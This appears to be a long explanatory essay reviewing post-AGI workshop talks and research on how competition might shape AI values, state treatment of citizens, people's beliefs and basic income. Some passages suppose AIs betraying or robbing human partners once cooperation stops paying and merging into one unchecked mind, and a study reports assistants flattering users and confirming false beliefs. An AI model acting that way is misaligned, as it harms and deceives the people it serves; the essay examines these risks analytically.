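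Diversity alone is worth little to anyone who cares about kindness, and plankton presumably have no values, so Millidge's claim that human values also came from competition is more important. He argues that selection favoured affection and friendship because groups whose members help one another beat individuals who fight alone. Curiosity and play helped animals explore, while anger and even envy helped them punish cheats and keep anyone from becoming too dominant. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. Millidge counts liberalism as another cultural invention, because it let people with different beliefs work together, and he says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

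A standard example from game theory shows why repeated dealings matter here. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that one betrayal ends cooperation for good. A player can then expect 3/(1 − *p*) points from always cooperating and 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) from cheating at once, so cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is 1/2 or more.

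Millidge gives six conditions under which cooperative values evolve, and he thinks AIs could break several of them.

| Condition | Its part in human values | What AIs might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One AI could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from working together | Partners have a reason to keep dealing with each other | AIs that each have a single, opposed goal would have little to trade |
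| Cheating that is possible but preventable | Many values exist to deter cheats | If AIs could read one another's minds, these values might lose their purpose |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay later for what they do now | AIs would probably remember better than humans |
| Good communication | Partners can agree on terms | AIs could exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save working out every case | An AI might calculate each time whether betrayal pays |

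Memory and communication are reasons to expect AIs to cooperate more than humans do. Unequal power may be less of a problem than it looks, because an AI stronger than any single rival still has to fear all of them together. But AIs might also cooperate so well that they merge. Millidge says empires stop growing partly because a pharaoh has to trust generals and tax collectors who may betray him, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. He accepts that merging might end in a single dominant mind with no rivals left to keep it in check.

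### Would the cooperators include humans?

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's talk objects that real friendship means caring about someone for their own sake, not cooperating because it is useful. People drop habits that stop being useful. For example, a child who always asks for a lift stops asking after learning to drive. The commenter argues that an AI that had learned to cooperate for strategic reasons would likewise betray its partners once it noticed that cooperation was no longer useful. Evolution built real care for others into humans, but a sufficiently strategic AI could get the benefits of cooperation without it.

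The condition about computing power makes this strong objection stronger, because an AI that calculates better has less need for a fixed disposition to be kind. Millidge's best answer is that language models learn from human culture and so already understand human values very well. That makes it easier to train them to care about those values, but an AI can understand a value without holding it.

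Even if AIs formed real friendships with each other, they might not extend them to us. In the game above, cheating loses because the victim can then withhold something valuable. Suppose instead that an AI gets 3 points a round from cooperating with a human, or 5 from robbing the human once and 3 a round afterwards without the human's help. For every value of *p*, the AI now scores higher by robbing the human, however long it expects the game to last. Patience and a good memory therefore don't protect a partner the AI can easily replace. Other AIs would have to protect the human by punishing such robbery, and they would need their own reasons to do so.

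Millidge himself argued against relying on property for leverage in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). His example, which Duvenaud also uses, is the aristocracy's decline during the Industrial Revolution. Merging with a larger mind doesn't obviously help either. One commenter describes a merger in which a party with 1% of the bargaining power receives 1% of the weight in the larger mind's goals. On those terms, the human share would fall towards zero if human bargaining power did.

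In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Andrew Critch, another speaker in Berkeley, asks which moral answers a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if each tried to give the same answer as the rest, knowing what pressures shape successful civilisations. "Stealing is bad" seems a likely candidate. But one reply to Critch was that a civilisation might agree that stealing from its own members is bad while stealing from outsiders is good. A commenter on Millidge's talk observed that humans' treatment of other animals is not encouraging for whoever ends up outside.

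A reply to the objections, apparently by Millidge, makes the more modest claim that competition *can* produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but that the resulting cooperation need not involve humans or match the values we think of as good. In the talk, Millidge suggested aligning as many AIs as possible to overlapping values, so that they would band together against any that weren't aligned. He also hoped that brain–computer interfaces would let humans take part at machine speed. He admitted that he had no really good answers.

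Ngo's model of parent and child avoids the problem of bargaining power, because good parents don't care for a baby in exchange for services. According to Schaeffer's notes, Ngo had earlier envisioned an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted, and was now trying to bring modern egalitarianism into it. The analogy helps describe what a healthy unequal relationship could look like, but it is less helpful for explaining how one would arise. Evolution gave parents their love for children who carry their genes, and AIs would need another source of care for humans. Most children also grow up to be their parents' equals, while humans might never catch up with AIs.

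### What one evolutionary history can support

Carlsmith needs only one possible rival with an advantage to refute the claim that good values can always keep up. When a listener pressed him, he admitted that this was a bit of a cheat, because he could pick the rival from every imaginable value system, while only some of them will arise in real competition. His argument doesn't establish how likely locusts are to appear. He expects some pressure in their direction, because agents that come to want power for its own sake may grow faster than agents that want it as a means, but a thought experiment can't measure how strong that pressure is.

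Millidge's example, the evolution of friendship, is enough to refute the claim that competition always destroys what is valuable, but we can't infer from it how often competition turns out well. Only creatures that value friendship would look back at their own evolution and be pleased that it produced friendship, so we would see a good result in our own history even if such results were rare. Other mammals add less evidence than we might expect from their number, because they share ancestors and many of the same conditions with us. Ants evolved cooperation separately and cooperate on a huge scale, but as far as anyone can tell, they don't form friendships.

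An analogy like this depends on how closely the old causes match the new ones. Millidge's conditions are useful because people can check at least some of them as AI develops, such as how unequal AI systems are in power, whether they can inspect one another, and what humans still have to offer them. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud defended historical parallels on similar grounds, writing that the main forces affecting the future are not a total mystery. States have competed for centuries while technology changed what they needed from their people, so there is a historical record to examine.

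## What history, models, measurements and scenarios show

### What competition has done to people before

In Vancouver, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes used this kind of record to argue that competition can make states treat their own citizens worse. The talk presented joint work with Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes argued that the way a society is organised affects both its people's welfare and its ability to compete. Societies that compete badly lose out to others, so competition selects among institutions over time. Under enough competitive pressure, even a technology that looks harmless can lower welfare if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit welfare.

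MacInnes and co-authors had earlier published "Anarchy as Architect" in International Studies Quarterly (2024). In the study of international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states. The article's subtitle links competitive pressure and technology to states' internal structure.

Farming is probably the best historical example. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that the median person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Farming spread anyway, and this didn't require anyone to want a world of farms. As Guive Assadi explains in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, farming communities grew faster and so could outfight hunter-gatherers, even though farmers had more infectious disease and, in many places, slavery.

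Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, which helped keep the samurai at the top of society. This lasted about 200 years. Then, in 1853, Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and showed the damage their cannons could do to the shore. Within a few decades, Japan had rebuilt itself as an industrial power. Dafoe says that new technology opens a door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

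The Japanese case shows that competition can take away a society's choice. It doesn't show that ordinary Japanese people were worse off afterwards, since competition destroyed a feudal order. Wiblin summarises Duvenaud as arguing that states needed educated, free people to compete. If that's right, competition may even have helped citizens over the last two centuries. It would then have made life worse for early farmers and better for modern citizens, because successful societies came to need a different kind of people.

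History gives good reason to think that selection acts on institutions, but we can't infer from it alone which way AGI will push. The argument that AGI will push against citizens rests on the claim that states will no longer need them, and no past state has been in that position. The historical cases were also picked to make a point, and nobody has counted how often competition improved people's lives and how often it made them worse. MacInnes's conclusion applies only under "sufficiently competitive conditions", which is hard to test unless someone specifies in advance how much competition is sufficient. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still moves governments.

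### Two states and a widening gap

Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied to MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply or attract imitators. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he argued that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare. This contradicts the idea that competition between states must erode welfare. However, it doesn't show whether the world would reach that equilibrium, and the result may not hold for more than two states.

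An example with invented numbers, not taken from Patell's work, illustrates what such an equilibrium would have to overcome. Suppose two states start with equal output, but one looks after its citizens and grows at 3% a year while the other neglects them and grows at 4%.

| | High-welfare state's share | Low-welfare state's share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 100 years | 28% | 72% |
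| After 500 years | 1% | 99% |

After a century, the high-welfare state's output has grown nineteenfold, and its citizens may be very comfortable. But they now depend on the goodwill of a neighbouring state with more than two and a half times their resources.

Now suppose that neglecting citizens leads to a penalty, such as trade restrictions, that lowers the second state's growth by one point. Both states then grow at 3% and their shares stay at 50%. If the penalty begins only after 100 years, the first state's share stays at 28% and the second's at 72%. If the penalty applies from the start but also lowers the first state's growth by half a point, the second still pulls ahead, though more slowly, and has about 62% after a century. The first state would have to accept slower growth every year or find a penalty that slows its own growth less.

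*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) reaches a gloomier conclusion from a model that also begins with two societies. These societies fight over land rather than keep growing. Each has producers, who work less when taxes rise, and officials, who live on the taxes. The officials would rather buy jewellery than swords, but they need swords to collect taxes.

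How many swords officials buy depends on how freely they can use them against producers. If courts can block every tax demand, swords bring in no revenue and officials won't buy any. If officials can take whatever they like by force, a few swords may be enough. State power is therefore greatest when officials are fairly free to use force. Levine and Modica prove that this is more freedom than would be best for welfare, unless state power also brings large public benefits.

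What protects a society in their model is a ratio:

(outsiders' strength + its own strength) / (outsiders' strength + its rival's strength)

Outsiders are forces that can disrupt either society from behind a sea or a mountain range. A society almost never loses land when its ratio against its rival is above a certain level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this level is 3 and that one society holds all the land and has a strength of 100, while its landless rival has a strength of 0. If the outsiders' strength is 10, the ruling society's ratio is (100 + 10)/(0 + 10), or 11, and it can rule for a very long time. If the outsiders' strength is 100, the ratio is (100 + 100)/(0 + 100), or 2, and the society will soon start to lose land.

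Strong outsiders keep any one society from dominating for long, which gives better institutions a chance to persist. When outsiders are weak, the society with the most state power rules most of the time, with high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. Rivals occasionally break its rule, but these interruptions are shorter than its periods of dominance.

Levine and Modica compare this with the historical record. A single state ruled China for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, and Egypt for about 87% of the 1,617 years to 1069 BCE. India and continental Europe after Rome are the main exceptions, and both had strong outsiders. Central Asia had about 5% of India's population and England about 8% of continental Europe's, while Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's. The pattern fits, but there are few cases, deciding who counts as an outsider takes some judgement, and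 the Mongols conquered China despite their small numbers.

Patell's result conflicts less with Levine and Modica's than it seems to. Patell argued that a good equilibrium exists, while Levine and Modica calculate where societies would spend most of their time. A good equilibrium could exist even if the world rarely enters it or soon leaves it. Both arguments can start from two contenders, so we can't settle the matter from the number of states without further assumptions about how states gain and lose power.

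Neither argument is about AI in particular, but two features of the Levine–Modica model look worrying after AGI. First, a state that ruled the whole Earth would have no human outsiders left to disrupt it. Second, officials in the model show restraint only because heavily taxed people work less. Machines wouldn't respond to taxes that way, so the restraint would weaken, just as implicit alignment does. We can't estimate from these models how likely any of this is, because nobody knows whether neglecting citizens after AGI would raise growth by a full percentage point, a tenth of a point or nothing.

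### What AI is doing to people's judgement

The effects of conflict between states take decades or centuries to appear, but researchers can already observe how people use AI. Two studies by workshop participants examine whether AI is changing what people believe and decide.

Tianyi Alex Qiu, another speaker in Vancouver, studies a loop in which language models learn opinions from people and pass them back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could make a population settle permanently on false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with errors, and an AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence more than once.

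The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how much the AI trusts each of them, and how much each of them trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If the product is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer; otherwise, it finds the truth. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. The model may overstate the risk, because people may put less trust in each opinion as the group grows, and because it leaves out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge outside the loop between people and the AI.

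Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and regularly consulted an "authority" that had read every copy's opinion. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the range of views. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. But the participants were all copies of one model, were instructed how far to trust the authority, and received no new facts that might have changed their minds.

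For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. A set of messages counts as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it tend to be far apart. The main analysis covered moral, political and religious concepts.

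Diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend in diversity bent downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model, which would suggest that training on recent human data was contributing to the feedback loop. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study, although the third result was weaker on other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

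Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect measure of what they believe. Someone who learns that a new version is good at a particular task may write about fewer things without changing any opinion. The study gives some support to the argument that AI could change how culture develops, but it falls far short of showing that people can no longer correct their culture.

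A larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks for harm inside single conversations. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the workshop's organisers, Douglas and Duvenaud, are co-authors. The study counts people as disempowered in a situation if they come to believe something false about it, judge it by values that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, or a user might ask it to make one personal decision after another.

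One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential for problems such as distorted beliefs in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 of these each day. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

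Actual harm was rarer or harder to see. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets something may never go back and tell the chatbot. But the ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case could still be rated severe.

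The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, even within the riskiest subjects. The rise could mean that AI was having a worse effect on people, that more vulnerable people had started to leave ratings, or that users had become more open about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause.

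The ratings may matter more for the question of equilibria. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential, and to those where they had apparently adopted a false belief, though not to those where they had acted and then regretted it. Training an AI to earn approval could therefore make this problem worse, but a company that refused to do so might lose users, much like the channel that sticks to long videos. Viewers regret clickbait, whereas most users who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. One encouraging result is that a model of the kind companies use to score answers during training, when tested, neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers by much.

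These findings also somewhat weaken the hope that loyal AI advisers will warn people before they lose control. In the worst conversations, the adviser flattered and agreed with people. A better-aligned AI might not do this, so the study is evidence about present assistants and the pressures on their makers, but only weak evidence about superintelligence. It also measures something much narrower than gradual disempowerment, since a person can get terrible advice about a marriage and still have a job and a vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be connected through work. If teams of humans and AIs outcompete humans working alone, but what they produce no longer reflects the humans' values, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it.

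### How much work still needs a human

AI companies' own research is a natural place to look for falling human participation, since these companies have the strongest models and strong reasons to use them. A company could estimate what share of its research projects an AI leads, or count how many of its code changes still need a human.

These two measures could give very different impressions of the same company, because an AI can lead a project that still needs human help at many points. AI companies also have more reason than most to automate their own work, so other employers may automate more slowly.

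Both measures track who does the work, not who has influence. The head of a company may decide what it builds without writing any of its code, and an engineer who approves every change without understanding it decides very little. A fall in participation would matter most if it also reduced people's ability to refuse, and neither measure tracks that ability.

### Scenarios and the price of a basic income

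Measurements describe the present, and past trends may not continue. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on preparing society for economic disruption from AI, uses scenarios to help people plan for outcomes they are "not politically ready to talk about", in the words of Schaeffer's notes. Her Vancouver talk used two axes, one running from AI that augments human labour to AI that replaces it, and the other from curtailed to open access.

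The two axes give four possible worlds. If AI augments labour and everyone can use it, most people can still earn a living and may earn more. If AI augments labour but access is curtailed, the gains go mainly to the workers and firms that have it. If AI replaces labour and only a few can use it, those few could collect nearly all the income. If AI replaces labour and everyone can use it, open access would help, but perhaps less than it first appears, because someone who owns no land, energy or factory may have little to use a free AI for.

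Scenarios alone don't show which world is likely. Yelizarova's group was working with the forecasting platform Metaculus to add predictions, though forecasters have no earlier transition to AGI to test their methods on. The axes also leave out what a state gains by treating its citizens well, a question that MacInnes, Patell, and Levine and Modica all address, so any of the four worlds could have a government that shares the wealth or one that keeps it.

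A basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, is a common proposal for worlds where AI replaces labour. After the San Diego workshop, Douglas credited Yelizarova with pointing out that a proper global basic income would be enormously expensive. The world has about 8.3 billion people and produces about $120 trillion a year, so paying everyone $100 a month would cost about $10 trillion a year, or 8% of world output. Paying $1,000 a month, which is still below the US poverty line for a single person, would cost about $100 trillion, or 83%.

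One reader objected that superintelligence would create so much wealth that 1% of AI companies would be enough, and guessed that even AGI might make cognitive labour 1,000 times cheaper. If that means 1% of the companies' yearly income, they would have to earn about $1,000 trillion a year to pay for even the smaller version, more than eight times what the world produces today. Each payment would buy more as prices fell, but not more of everything. Douglas also reported Korinek's advice to talk about relative prices instead of lower costs. Legal advice could become almost free while land became harder to afford.

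The optimists are right that with enough growth, the world could afford to pay everyone an income. If world output grew tenfold, even $1,000 a month per person would take only about 8% of it. Output would grow tenfold in 78 years at 3% a year, or in less than nine years at 30%.

Douglas's reply was mostly about the transition. Governments could set up the payments early, but the system would then have to survive an enormous economic upheaval. Or they could wait until the money was there, but by then the people who needed it might have little leverage left. The problem is worse for a global scheme, because most recipients would live in countries without a large AI industry and couldn't vote in the countries where the profits arise. Even a democracy that was generous to its own citizens could leave them out.
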